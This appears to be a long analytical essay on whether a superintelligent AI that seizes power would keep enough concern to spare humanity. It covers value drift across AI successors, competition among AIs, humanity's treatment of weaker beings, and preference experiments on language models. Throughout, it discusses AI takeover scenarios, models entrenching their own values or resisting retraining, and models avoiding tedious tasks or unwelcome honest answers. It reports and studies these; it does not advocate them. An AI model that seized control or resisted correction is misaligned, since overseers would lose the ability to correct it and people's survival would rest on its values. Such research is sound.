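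In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith argues that AIs with alien motives might be safe enough, and he is more hopeful about this than Yudkowsky and Soares. He compares them to image classifiers, which sort pictures in partly alien ways and are fooled by some doctored images that would never fool a person, yet can still be reliable enough for real use. He still considers it extremely dangerous to rely on alien motives to stop an AI smarter than humans from seizing power over them when it has the chance.

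## Whether humane values survive self-modification

An AI might at first care enough about people to spare them, but later stop caring. The AI that takes over may be many versions later than the one its developers trained, and people's survival would also depend on the values of every version after the takeover. Value drift is a change in an agent's values, over time or across successors, that its earlier self would not have endorsed. Four processes could change an AI's values, and each threatens a weak concern for people in a different way.

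### Four ways for values to change

A single AI can change its values by reflecting on them, without being retrained. Suppose it dislikes breaking promises and hurting people, and then finds that keeping a certain promise would hurt someone. It decides that it cared about promises mainly because breaking them hurts people, and from then on it breaks any promise that seems harmless to break. Each step looked reasonable to it at the time.

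Retraining a model on its own outputs can change its values without any such reasoning. Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers to questions about closing factories, and 600 of them mention the workers' families. A filter keeps the 500 shortest answers, of which 200 mention the families. After retraining on those 500, the model will mention families about 40 percent of the time, down from 60 percent, even though nobody intended to make it less considerate.

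An AI can also build a separate successor. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, imagines an AI whose makers rewarded it for producing paperclips. It learned to make them by bending metal and came to value bending. It then trains a more capable AI with the same reward, which finds casting more efficient and comes to value casting. The successor makes more paperclips, but by the first AI's values it is a dangerous failure.

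Finally, the mix of values in a population of AIs can change even if each AI keeps its own. Suppose half the population checks each successor's values and so takes two months to build one, while the other half skips the checks and takes one month. If every AI, old or new, keeps building at its group's pace, the careless group grows 4,096-fold in a year and the careful group 64-fold. The careful AIs fall from half of the population to about 1.5 percent.

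### Why an agent would protect its values

Omohundro (2008) gave the classic argument for expecting values to last in *The basic AI drives*. He argued that sufficiently advanced AIs of any design will tend to preserve their goals unless their designers deliberately counteract this. An AI that loves books will resist becoming one that burns them, because it would consider the result terrible by its present values. In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) argued that an AI would study itself closely before altering anything, because a change to its goals affects everything it does afterwards. It would also spell out goals that its builders had left implicit, so that later versions would not lose them by accident.

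This reasoning also applies to weak concerns. Suppose an AI would give up a billionth of its resources to keep people alive. If its next upgrade were certain to remove that concern, it should be willing to give up nearly as much to prevent this. For an AI that has no rivals and values all reachable galaxies equally, losing a billionth of its resources is equivalent to a delay of about five years. If the upgrade had only a 1 percent chance of removing the concern, the AI should still accept a delay of about 18 days to rule that out. An AI that cares enough to spare people therefore usually has some reason to preserve that concern.

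Omohundro allowed for a few exceptions. An AI might delete part of its goals to save storage space if it never expected to use that part. It might also give itself a desire to punish anyone who harms it, even at a loss to itself, and reveal that desire to deter rivals. Such a desire could be bad for people who resisted a takeover. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds that a very poor AI might accept payment to promote a marketer's products, and that a defeated one would rather keep some of its original goals than be destroyed. By the same logic, a humane AI that lost a struggle with other AIs might agree to a merger that kept only part of its concern for people.

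Goal preservation protects whatever the AI already values, including any mistakes in those values. An AI that had learned to value people looking content would judge any proposed correction by how content it would make people look. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, discusses a related hope that people could trick an AI with alien goals into believing that it wants a wonderful future, so that it would rebuild itself to have that goal. It answers that an AI clever enough to rebuild itself so reliably would probably notice the trick.

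Omohundro's argument was about an agent that ranks all outcomes on a single scale, and it fits other minds less well. An AI that learned from human text is more likely to have a jumble of goals, some of which matter only in certain situations. Such an AI will tend to protect its strongest goal, but nobody knows which of its weaker goals would last. We can learn little about this from humans, because they don't live long enough for their values to settle completely.

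### How present behaviour can steer retraining

An AI may be able to protect its values even if it has no consistent ranking of outcomes. One that behaves humanely could write humane training examples for its next version, avoid unfamiliar situations in which it might behave differently, or build a separate system that shares its values. Its humane behaviour would then help to preserve itself, even if the underlying network had no stable preference for behaving that way.

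*Did Claude 3 Opus align itself via gradient hacking?* (2026) describes a version of this that the model need not intend. When a model writes that it is acting out of concern for someone, those words become part of the text it is continuing, which makes a caring continuation more likely. If training rewards the answer, it may also strengthen the concern that produced it. The essay's technical reason for expecting this is that training mostly changes the parts of a network that were active while the model wrote the answer, since inactive parts receive almost no correction. But active parts can also strengthen their connections to other motives, as the essay acknowledges.

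The essay also points out that this loop amplifies whatever values a model already has, so a selfish model could entrench its selfishness the same way. A model might also write kind explanations because it is playing a character who only pretends to be kind. In experiments, some models have tried to stop retraining from changing their values, but the idea that this loop gave any of them those values is still a hypothesis.

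### When many values become one

An AI could become less humane by reflecting on its values, even if it made no errors in copying them. AI researcher Richard Ngo's *Value systematization* describes an agent that learns to represent its earlier values as examples or special cases of simpler and broader ones. Scientists did something similar with beliefs when they came to treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of relativity. Utilitarians do it with values, starting with much the same moral intuitions as everyone else and ending up caring mainly about total welfare, which accounts for many of those intuitions and overrides others.

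Ngo expects an AI's early values to stay close to whatever earned reward in training. They might include obedience, honesty, curiosity and a liking for more tools. At first these values would restrain each other, since seizing power would conflict with several of them. But the AI might come to see curiosity, tools and stockpiled resources as forms of power over the world, and then pursue power directly. It might likewise combine its wishes to connect emotionally with people and to look trustworthy into a wish for influence over them.

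Ngo also imagines a potentially better outcome, in which an AI combines human morality and cooperation with other AIs into benevolence towards agents in general. That value would cover people, but there might be trillions of AIs and only 8 billion people. Human survival would depend on whether benevolence meant respecting existing agents or producing as much welfare as possible. An AI that merged its dislike of killing and cruelty into the single aim of reducing suffering might not object to painless human extinction.

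A small concern that doesn't fit under the simpler value may instead be discarded. Ngo notes that if an AI merges all but one of its values, the one left over makes the whole set much more complicated, so further training may remove it. A faint wish to spare people could easily be the one left over, particularly if nothing the AI does in training depends on it.

But agents also tend to keep their existing values and goals, which Ngo calls conservatism. He expects early human-level AIs to be more conservative than people, because artificial networks have more capacity and data than brains and so less need to simplify. He therefore doubts that an AI would come to want something as simple and absurd as a particular molecular shape, which its earlier versions would see as an alien goal. He also notes that simplicity depends on the concepts a mind already uses, so "human flourishing" may be nearly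 as simple as "power" to a mind that understands people well.

Ngo offers this as a framework for thinking about AI, but he had no clear example of an AI making such a change, even in its beliefs. The closest he could find was grokking, in which a network that seems to have stopped learning suddenly finds a general solution after much more training. His account still gives good reason to doubt that an AI's current behaviour settles whether its humane values would last. He suggests that a new situation might trigger the change, as a politician may think seriously about what to do with power only after winning an election. An AI that had just taken over would also be in a new situation.

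### Personas without a model to follow

*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, a 2026 essay, raises a related worry about AIs that begin as human-like characters. It assumes, for the sake of argument, that Marks and colleagues are right that later training selects and refines a character the model learned from text. But that text contains no examples of real superintelligence, so a model that becomes superintelligent has to extrapolate how its character would think.

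The essay illustrates the problem with nonsense words. A kind character from 2026 has no opinion about "plorking" humanity's "greenge", and a superintelligence will face choices involving concepts just as unfamiliar to anyone alive today. People who became much cleverer would form opinions about such things in a human way, by adjusting their goals as their picture of the world changed. An AI would form its opinions through enormous amounts of training on tasks such as programming and mathematics. The essay argues that even if both started with the same values, they would end up with different ones, and that the difference would be fatal for the future because value is fragile.

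One commenter replied that people who grew into superintelligences would have no example to follow either. How well the comparison with AI holds depends on how those people were enhanced. Choosing among embryos seems fairly safe but has a limit, while directly enhancing adult brains might damage people's values much as training could damage an AI's. Another commenter doubted that a model would ever realise it was now superintelligent and have to guess how to behave, and expected the motives that developers had strengthened all along to mostly persist. This commenter worried more about a character that had always resented its work and hid its resentment until it was strong enough that it no longer had to.

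The essay makes a good case that such an AI would not build the future people would choose after long thought. Its case that people would die is weaker. An AI can know that living people don't want to die without having an opinion about greenge, and current models already understand this. The danger is that new concepts will change how the AI applies the old ones. For instance, a superintelligence might conclude that replacing someone with a close copy does not count as killing them, and act on this before anyone could object.

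### What competition removes

Competition among AIs could select against humane values even if none of the AIs would endorse losing them. As AIs build more AIs, some will care slightly more about people and others will be slightly better at acquiring resources. Those that acquire resources fastest will have the most descendants. Many expect a faint concern for people to disappear, because it doesn't help an AI compete.

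How fast humane values would disappear depends on what an AI has to give up to keep them. Suppose a humane AI spends a billionth of its output on people and reinvests the rest, while its rival reinvests everything and doubles in size every month. The humane AI would take more than a billion months to fall to half its rival's size. But even something that began as a single atom would use up the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe after about 266 doublings, long before the humane AI fell noticeably behind.

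Limiting industrial growth at the start is a far bigger sacrifice, because a month's delay can leave an AI at half its rivals' size. Some AIs could avoid this loss by growing as fast as possible and acting on their concern for people only once their position was secure. Their concern would survive, but they might act on it too late to save people, who need a habitable Earth while the AIs compete, unless the AIs store their minds and revive them afterwards.

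Competition could end early if one AI gained an unbeatable lead, or if the AIs made agreements they could all verify. One commenter on LessWrong would be moderately surprised if superintelligences never learned to cooperate this well, but asked how many generations of AIs would compete first. If concern for people had disappeared by then, no AI would negotiate for it in the agreement.

Competition also does not restore AI systems' concern for people once something else has weakened it. A new generation that happens to care less about people suffers no competitive disadvantage, so its successors inherit the weaker concern.

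### How small risks add up

If each generation has probability p of keeping a concern for people, and the generations are independent, the concern survives n generations with probability pⁿ. If p is 99 percent, the concern has about a 37 percent chance of surviving 100 generations.

| Chance of keeping the concern each time | After 10 generations | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
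| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The formula reasonably assumes that a lost concern never comes back. Salib, writing as petersalib on the AI Alignment Forum, argued that a successor whose values had drifted would not want to revert to the original values, because it would want to protect its new ones. He allowed that an AI might learn to predict such a change just before it happened and stop improving itself, but he was not sure it could.

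Independence is a much worse assumption. Successive generations will probably use similar methods, so a method that preserves the concern once is likely to do so again. Suppose there is an even chance that the AIs' method never fails and an even chance that it fails 2 percent of the time. The average risk is still 1 percent per generation, but the concern has a 57 percent chance of surviving a hundred generations, compared with 37 percent if failures were independent. Over a thousand generations, the chance is about 50 percent rather than almost zero.

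The risk of losing concern for humans can also change from one generation of AI to the next. If each generation is better than the last at checking its successor, so that a 1 percent risk halves every time, the concern has about a 98 percent chance of lasting forever. If each generation trains on text from a slightly less caring predecessor and the risk doubles every time, the chance that the concern survives falls to about 18 percent after seven generations. If AIs quickly learn to preserve their values, most of the danger lies in the first few generations, which people can still inspect.

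An AI's concern for people can also fade gradually over many generations. A weight of one billionth on people is about 60 times what an AI would need to accept a month's delay. If each generation cared just 4 percent less than the one before, that margin would be gone after about a hundred generations. Each change would be so small that an AI might judge its successor close enough to itself.

### Whether simple goals have an advantage

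Some people fear that AIs with human-like values will be overtaken by AIs with much simpler ones. An AI with a messy set of learned values may not know exactly what those values are, so it can't easily confirm that an improved version shares them, and it may hesitate to improve itself. An AI with a short, explicit goal, probably one that has nothing to do with people, could copy that goal into each new version and improve much faster.

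Salib's analysis weakens this argument, at least for AIs trained the way developers train them now. An AI may not want what is measured by its objective function, the formula that scores it in training. Like the agent that learned to collect shields, it may pursue something that was only correlated with reward in training. The objective function may be short and easy to copy, but Salib points out that such learned goals are scattered across billions of numbers in the network, so copying the function would not copy them.

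An AI can create a rival even if it copies its goal perfectly. If its goal is to maximise the metal that it bends itself, the copy's goal will be to maximise the metal that the copy bends, and the two will compete for metal. Salib expects such self-centred goals to be common, because training usually rewards an AI only for what it does itself.

So an AI has this advantage only if it pursues a goal that is written down where it can read it, and that goal must be about the world rather than the AI itself. A simple reward does not automatically produce such an AI, though developers might build one by some other method. Messy AIs can also become more powerful without training a new mind, by running on faster hardware or making exact copies of themselves. A copy inherits complicated values as easily as simple ones. Salib sees some risk in both methods, because large groups of copies may act in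 ways no member intended, and a mind running thousands of times faster may come to want different things. Still, both seem safer than training a new mind from scratch.

An AI that doesn't care whether its values survive would have an even greater speed advantage than one with simple goals, because it could build a successor without checking anything. The main danger to humane AIs in a race may therefore be competitors that are less careful, whatever their goals.

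### AIs that wait

If AIs understand this danger, they may prefer not to race at all. Salib argues that an AI has the same reason to fear a more capable successor as people have to fear AI. Whether it holds back depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, seeing the risk in doing so, and aligning the improved version. An AI that could align its successors before it saw the risk would never need to stop, while one that could only improve itself by then would do so until it saw the risk.

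Salib thinks AIs will probably be able to see the risk before they can improve themselves or solve alignment, because self-improvement requires much of the same understanding and alignment requires nearly all of it. He expects them to solve alignment last. He therefore predicts that AI progress will level off for a time around human ability, at least if the AIs get to decide. They might still be drawn into an arms race with one another, as people have been, but Salib cites work in algorithmic game theory suggesting that AIs could cooperate to avoid this more easily than people can.

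*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes a scenario in which influential groups of AIs enforce such a pause on everyone, including reckless companies. It also argues that if AIs become competent and coordinated enough to prevent drift in all their descendants, even a minimal concern for humanity could last indefinitely. The commenter who thought such a pause very unlikely argued that it requires AIs to prefer their current values over the possibly better values of smarter successors. Many humans are attached to their own values in this way, but the commenter saw no reason to expect the same of AIs.

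Developers built the current versions of Claude and ChatGPT with help from earlier versions. For now, developers decide whether to build the next model, and they would probably retrain an AI that refused to help.

Current models help to build their successors, even though they can explain the risks of misaligned successors in detail. This counts somewhat against Salib's prediction. The models may not care what their successors value, they may trust their developers to handle the risks, or their training may have made them keen to do the work they are given. A cautious model could still slow development without refusing to help, by telling everyone who asked that building superintelligence now would be unwise.

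A pause would give people more time to work on alignment and inspect existing AIs. But it would preserve concern for people only in AIs that already had it. Salib's argument applies equally to an AI whose only goal is bent metal, which would also wait until it could build a successor that shared that goal.

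## How humans have treated weaker beings

Any hope that an AI would inherit some human decency assumes something about how decently humans treat weaker beings. People already hold overwhelming power over other animals, and some peoples have held it over others. Christiano appealed to this record when he estimated that humans devote more than one millionth of their resources to kindness towards weaker beings. Critics appeal to it too, since factory farming might be a reason not to want an AI to resemble us.

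### Conservation, farming and extinction

The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) tracks spending on nature-based solutions, which protect, restore or sustainably manage ecosystems and also benefit people. This spending came to $220 billion in 2023, about 0.2 percent of world output, according to UNEP's *State of Finance for Nature 2026* (2026). Some of it paid for wastewater management and sustainable farming, which people want largely for their own benefit. Governments spent $82 billion domestically on biodiversity and landscapes, or about 0.07 percent of world output. Private philanthropy, probably the least self-interested source, gave $271 million, or between 0.0002 and 0.0003 percent.

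Even the philanthropists' share is more than 100,000 times the one part in 60 billion that an AI would lose through a month's delay. But this money doesn't quite measure kindness in Christiano's sense of helping existing creatures get what they want. Conservation mostly protects species and habitats, and conservationists often kill rats and goats to save an island's birds.

UNEP also estimates that $7.3 trillion went to activities that damage nature, 33 times as much as went to nature-based solutions. About a third was public subsidy for things like fossil fuels, farming and water use, and the rest was private finance for industries that put heavy pressure on ecosystems. People spent very little of this money in order to do damage. The estimate does not account for what individual companies do to limit the harm.

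People slaughtered 83 billion land animals for meat in 2022, according to Our World in Data's *More than 80 billion land animals are slaughtered for meat every year*. Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* gives 85.4 billion for 2023, more than ten for every person alive, and the total was growing about twice as fast as the human population. Green Queen, a food news site, reports an estimate that 74 percent of farmed land animals, about 23 billion at any one time, live on factory farms. Farmed fish are harder to count, but BusinessDay carried estimates of 211 to 339 million killed each day, or roughly 77 to 124 billion a year.

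Biologists measure species loss in extinctions per million species-years. A rate of 1 means that one species in a million dies out each year. *Potential plant extinctions with the loss of the Pleistocene mammoth steppe* gives a natural rate of 0.1 to 1 and an estimated rate of 150 to 260 over the past 500 years. Recorded extinctions alone imply a much lower rate. Wiens and Saban (2025), in *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated*, used data from the International Union for Conservation of Nature, which had assessed 163,022 species and listed 989 as extinct. That is about 12 extinctions per million species-years over five centuries, which is still at least ten times the natural rate. The higher estimates allow for species that disappeared without anyone recording them.

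Extinctions have not always increased as humans gained power. Stolte (2025), in *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows*, describes an analysis of 912 extinctions by the same two biologists. It found that losses of plants, arthropods and land vertebrates peaked about a century ago and have since declined, although human industry has grown enormously. Wiens attributes the decline partly to people working to save species. Another cause may be that many of the most vulnerable island species were already extinct. However, Mongabay's *A slowdown, not salvation* (2025) reports that surviving species are still becoming less abundant.

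### Conquest and protection in the Andaman Islands

The people of the Andaman Islands, in the Bay of Bengal, have been both conquered and protected. In 1858 Britain founded a penal colony at Port Blair, on land where the Great Andamanese lived. The British wanted a harbour and a remote place to keep prisoners. The islanders fought the settlement and lost, and measles, syphilis and other introduced diseases then killed far more of them than the fighting had. The Great Andamanese numbered several thousand before the colony. The 1901 census counted 625, and the 1961 census counted 19.

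The people of North Sentinel Island, in India's Andaman Islands, still live as they choose. There are probably fewer than 200 of them, and they attack most people who land. India could easily remove them, but it forbids anyone to approach and patrols the surrounding sea. When the islanders killed an American missionary in 2018, India did not try to punish them. The island is small, and India gives up almost nothing by leaving it alone.

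Britain had been less restrained. In 1880 a party led by Maurice Vidal Portman, a British officer who hoped to make friends with the islanders, carried off an elderly couple and four children. The couple soon fell ill and died, and the British sent the children home with presents. Portman's interest did these people more harm than complete indifference would have.

The difference in outcomes fits the idea that people spare the weak when doing so takes little sacrifice. But comparing two peoples can't isolate the cause, because attitudes to colonised peoples also changed a great deal between 1858 and the present. North Sentinel may owe its safety to better values as much as to its lack of a good harbour.

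### Sorting the harms by cause

Humans have harmed weaker beings for several reasons, some of which would not apply to an AI that had no use for people and would give up little by sparing them.

| Cause of harm | Human example | Would it remain for such an AI? |
|---|---|---|
| The victims are useful | Factory farming, slavery | No |
| Competition for land | Clearing forests for crops, the colony at Port Blair | Yes, but it would be weak once the AI had resources beyond Earth |
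| Indifference to side effects | Rats that ships brought to islands, introduced diseases | Yes, unless the AI cared at least slightly |
| Hatred | The Holocaust | Only if the AI hated people, but then the low cost of sparing them would not help |

Most harms have more than one cause. The Great Andamanese lost land that the British wanted, then died mostly from diseases that the British hadn't meant to spread. A slave owner may start by wanting labour and come to despise the people who provide it.

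Humans harm more animals each year because they are useful than for any other reason. That reason for harm would disappear if AI systems had no use for humans. It is also the least likely to end a species, because farmers breed replacements for the animals they kill. Billions of chickens live badly, but the chicken is in no danger of dying out. A species with no use would not be farmed, but it would also lose the protection of being bred for use.

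Extinctions come mostly from the second and third causes. Hatfield, Allen and colleagues, in *The greatest extinction event in 66 million years?*, cite an estimate that about 1,000 bird species died out after people settled the Pacific islands. The settlers hunted some of these birds, and the rats that came with them raided nests. Wiens and Saban found that 76 percent of the plant and animal genera lost since 1500 lived only on islands, where invasive species are the main cause of extinction. On the continents, habitat loss matters more. People caused these extinctions while pursuing other goals, without needing to dislike the species or profit from their deaths. Soares and Christiano imagine an AI's industry wrecking the climate in much the same way.

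Some extinctions that seem to show human indifference were instead caused by ignorance. Sailors who carried rats to islands in canoes and trading ships did not know that a few rats could wipe out a species of flightless bird. A superintelligence would foresee most of its side effects, so it would wipe out humanity only if it accepted that result. Foresight removes one common cause of extinction, but it helps people only if the AI cares whether they survive.

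Unlike the other causes, hatred makes people give something up in order to kill. Nazi Germany murdered about 6 million Jews, including workers whose labour its war industries needed. Many perpetrators believed lies about their victims, and others went along because refusing seemed dangerous. An AI that had already won would have little reason to fear its peers' disapproval and should be harder to fool about people. But it could still have learned resentment from the human characters in its training text.

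### Whether factory farming is a fair comparison

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that humans' treatment of weaker beings is not a good guide to how a mature superintelligence would treat people, because it would have no use for them. The essay makes the same argument about conquered populations and lower classes, whom the powerful treated badly while taking labour or taxes from them.

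The argument holds for a mature superintelligence, but an AI could have uses for people before then. Until robots could run mines and power stations, an AI that had seized control would depend on human workers, and it might treat them as other conquerors have treated theirs. It might also want people for experiments. Laboratories keep mice to learn from them, and an AI curious about its own origins could keep humans for the same reason. These experiments might need very few people, so they give little reason to expect everyone to survive, and there would be good reason to worry about how the survivors were treated.

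The argument also fails to explain why people have wiped out many species they had no use for. According to the essay, preserving the species now in danger is difficult or burdensome in some way. People may not know that they are harming a species, may fail to coordinate its protection, or may have to put up with damage it does. In the discussion under the essay, a critic replied that humanity has a bad record of making even small sacrifices, citing indigenous peoples and extinct species, and asked why AIs trained on human data would be any better. The critic added that wanting something isn't enough unless one wants it enough to make it happen.

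The extinction of the Bramble Cay melomys, a small Australian rodent, supports the critic's view. Erosion and storms wiped out its only known population, which lived on one low island. Hatfield and colleagues describe it as the first mammal whose extinction is almost entirely due to human-caused climate change. Keeping a few dozen of the rodents in cages would have been cheap, unlike stopping climate change. Nobody moved any to safety in time, though plenty of people would have said they preferred the species to survive.

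Officials with thousands of threatened species to think about probably had no attention left for this one. A defender of the essay could therefore count attention among the resources needed to save a species. But if every kind of neglect counts as a shortage of resources, then any species that dies out by definition needed a lot of resources to save, and the claim no longer predicts anything. A better defence is that an AI would not be short of attention. It would almost certainly notice the species that built it, and it could give the matter more thought than all the world's conservation agencies have given to all their work. Humans could still go unprotected if many AIs were in charge and each left the job to the others.

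Another participant replied to the critic that people make some effort to preserve endangered species and historical objects, and that a similar fraction of an AI's resources would be enough to keep humanity in existence. UNEP's figures support this by a wide margin. The critic agreed, but added that "we don't get to choose what existence means". Conservation has the same limitation, since rangers decide where a protected herd may roam and how large it may grow, and zoos decide which animals will breed.

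### The octopus civilisation

The essay compares how AIs might treat humans to how people would treat a newly discovered civilisation of intelligent octopuses, which it considers a closer comparison than farming. It claims that if letting the octopuses live on were completely safe and required almost nothing of people, humans probably wouldn't want them to die out or suffer. It suggests that training on human text, or partly successful attempts at alignment, might leave AIs with about that much concern for humans.

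The example removes the other motives, because the octopuses provide no labour or meat, occupy nothing that people need, and threaten nobody. If most people would still spare them, human values include some concern for strangers of another species that doesn't depend on getting anything back or on the octopuses being like us. The example also makes the harms in the table look less like evidence of what humans want for its own sake, since nearly all of them, apart from those that come from hatred, happened while people were pursuing something else.

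An intuition like this can't show how strong the concern is. "Almost nothing" might mean a trillionth of humanity's resources or a thousandth, and people can imagine the case without finding out which. They also imagine making the decision themselves, when in reality it might fall to a mining company that had found nickel under the octopus capital. People say generous things about hypothetical creatures, but they already catch and eat large numbers of real octopuses, which are intelligent even though they have no civilization.

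North Sentinel is probably the nearest thing to a real test of the octopus intuition, and the result supports that intuition. The islanders are useless to India and pose no danger to anyone who stays away. But they are human, unlike octopuses, and India's restraint came only after the Great Andamanese, who lived nearby, had almost died out. The Great Andamanese were an existing civilisation too. Their treatment doesn't refute the intuition, because their land was worth something to the British, but it shows how easily a modest benefit can outweigh concern for a people the powerful barely know.

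The example also doesn't show whether an AI would share the intuition or merely predict it. At most, it undercuts the claim that an AI with human values would obviously treat us as we treat chickens. If training did pass on those values, humans who were useless and harmless to the AI would have a stronger claim to good treatment under them than chickens have.

### Power that other people could check

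All of this evidence comes from people whose power had limits. Even brutal empires had to worry about rebellion, rival states and the loyalty of their own soldiers. India's government could face opposition from courts, newspapers and voters if it cleared North Sentinel Island for a resort. Some of the restraint may therefore come from fear of other humans, and an AI with nobody to fear would lack that reason for restraint.

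Limited power also made people crueller in some ways. Farmers cleared forests because they needed food, and governments attacked neighbours who might otherwise have attacked them. Rich people sometimes pay to protect animals that hungry people would eat. An AI that had won completely would be richer and safer than any human ruler has been, so these pressures would be weaker. We can't tell from history which effect is larger, because nobody has ever been in that position.

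People within a society also differ in their values, and protection often depends on the few who care most. A species can survive because several hundred enthusiasts devote their lives to it and everyone else is willing to let them. The 0.07 percent that governments spend on biodiversity and landscapes is an average over people who would give a great deal and people who would give nothing. If one AI, or millions of copies of it, controlled everything, there might be no such minority. Concern for humans would have to be part of that AI's values, because if training had left it out, there would be no dissenting group to protect them.

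## Experiments on the values of language models

The human record is relevant to this dispute only if training passes some human concern on to AIs. Since 2025, researchers have looked for such concern in language models by asking them to choose between outcomes. They have also altered models' training to see how easily the models' values shift.

### Whether models have stable preferences

If a model favours human survival under one wording but not another, it has no settled concern for people that later versions could inherit. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for settled preferences in 23 models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and made each model choose between pairs by answering only A or B. They presented each pair in both orders, since the order can sway the answer, and looked for a single ranking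 that would explain the choices.

The ranking gives each outcome x an average value μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), because a model doesn't always answer the same question in the same way. The probability that it picks x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ[(μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Two outcomes with equal averages each win half the time. If x is ahead by one unit of the combined spread, it wins about 84 percent of the time.

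Rankings of this kind fitted the more capable models better. The largest models showed circular preferences (x over y, y over z and z over x) in under 1 percent of cases, whereas random answers would do so 25 percent of the time. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the outcome they had ranked highest more than 60 percent of the time.

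Some of this order may come from the forced-choice format. Someone who has to say A or B will produce a ranking even of things they don't care about. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer that they had no preference or that it depended, and between 48 and 100 percent of their stated preferences were neutral, depending on the model. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) also found that the answers depend on how the question is asked.

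In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) set a harder test, which checks whether models still prefer an outcome after it improves. Someone who would rather have a week's holiday than a new bicycle should still choose the holiday if it becomes two weeks long. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from worst to best, and compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives. A model passed a comparison only if improving the outcome never made the model less likely to choose it. GPT-5.4 passed 41 percent of the time when it answered at once and 59 percent when it could reason first. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better, with 54 and 74 percent. The test is strict, since one small dip across the seven versions counts as a failure, but the results still cast doubt on the claim that greater capability alone makes models' preferences coherent.

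A model that answers A or B also doesn't have to act on its answer. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models carry out whichever task they chose, and still found that more capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences. The models tended to avoid long tasks when the work was tedious, and they avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. These results support Mazeika's claim about coherence, but they concern preferences about work, so they don't show whether a model would protect anyone.

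The models' answers are too orderly to be random, but they change with the question more than a fixed scale of values would allow. This is roughly what one would expect if the models were playing a character they had learned.

### How models weigh human lives

Mazeika and colleagues also asked models to compare different numbers of lives in different countries. For each country they fitted the curve

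U(N) = a ln N + b,

where N is the number of lives, and worked out how many lives in one country the model treated as equal to one life in another. GPT-4o would trade about 10 American lives for one Japanese life. It also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, though the same model may deny such preferences when someone asks it outright.

This is favouritism rather than hostility, because the curve rises with every life saved as long as a is positive. An AI with these values would want Americans to live, only less than it wanted Japanese people to live. The shape of the curve is more worrying, because on a logarithmic curve most of the value comes from the first few million people. Nothing in the experiment justifies extending the curve to all 8 billion people, but if it did hold that far, saving 8 million of them would give the AI about 70 percent of the value of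 saving everyone, and it might settle for a small surviving population.

The same experiments bear on how much an AI would mind waiting. When Mazeika and colleagues offered GPT-4o $1,000 now or more money later, it discounted the future hyperbolically, as people tend to. Under this rule, something t months away is worth 1/(1 + kt) of what it would be worth now. If k is 0.01 and an AI expects steady benefits for 10 billion years, a month's delay would lose it about 0.05 percent of their total discounted value, roughly 30 million times the share of galaxies it would lose. We don't know whether a model's answers about dollars would carry over to galaxies, but they don't support the assumption that AIs will be patient.

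Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, repeated part of the original study with five models and 50 outcomes. The models chose between outcomes either in answer to a bare question or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The overall order of the outcomes hardly changed between contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, but for a typical pair of outcomes the highest rate of exchange was about 2.5 times the lowest. The amount of money a model treated as equal to a human life could nearly double.

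Answers about human life and self-preservation were among the least stable. In the school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI's self-modification above preventing one death in six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions in the video script and for none in the other three contexts. Trhlik and colleagues did not test whether the model's preferences changed or only its view of what the user expected. Either explanation makes it hard to predict an AI's future conduct from a table of its values, because nobody has asked these questions in the relevant context, where the AI is running the world.

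Larger models also agreed with one another more closely in Mazeika's study. This fits the cultural version of the generic values hypothesis but can't support the universal version, because all these models learned from much the same human text. Mazeika and colleagues also attribute the agreement to this overlap in training text. The larger models mostly gave lower rankings to outcomes in which an AI gained power through physical force, though some capable models were exceptions. Larger models were also less willing to accept future changes to their preferences, and in other experiments some models have resisted such changes.

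### Preferences that do not motivate

A model might rank human survival highly and still do nothing about it. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether a model works harder for outcomes it says it prefers. They first confirmed that seven models had consistent rankings, which correctly predicted 94 percent of the choices the researchers had held back. Then they asked each model to write a competition entry, such as an essay or a grant proposal, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. Often the outcome was saving the lives of people from a country the model had ranked high or low.

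Other models judged the results without knowing what the sponsor had promised. Across 8,400 pairs, the work done for a preferred outcome won 51.2 percent of the decided comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. Promising a preferred outcome also didn't produce better work than promising no outcome. Urging the models to try hard produced the better piece 77 percent of the time, so they were capable of better work.

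One weakness is that the high and low outcomes were often both good. A model might reasonably make the same effort to save lives in either country. It might also have doubted that the sponsor existed. But it could have doubted that the competition was important too, and appeals to that importance still worked.

The models did respond to one kind of consequence, writing worse when winning would fund something harmful. Their work then won only about 40 percent of the time against work with no cause attached. Zhou and Ackerman had picked harms that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so this training seems to affect what models do in a way that their ranked preferences do not. This is mildly encouraging, since humanity would need a powerful AI to refrain from killing people more than to be enthusiastic about them. But a learned reluctance to help with recognised harms may not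 extend to a harm that nobody thought to train against, such as overheating the planet with industry.

### What models learn from text about AI

The hope that AIs will inherit some human decency depends on pretraining having effects that later training doesn't erase. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training small language models (6.9 billion parameters each) from scratch. The models differed mainly in how much text about AI they were trained on, and what kind. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. Two more were trained on the ordinary text plus millions of invented documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which AIs faced dangerous choices and behaved badly (for one model) or well (for the other).

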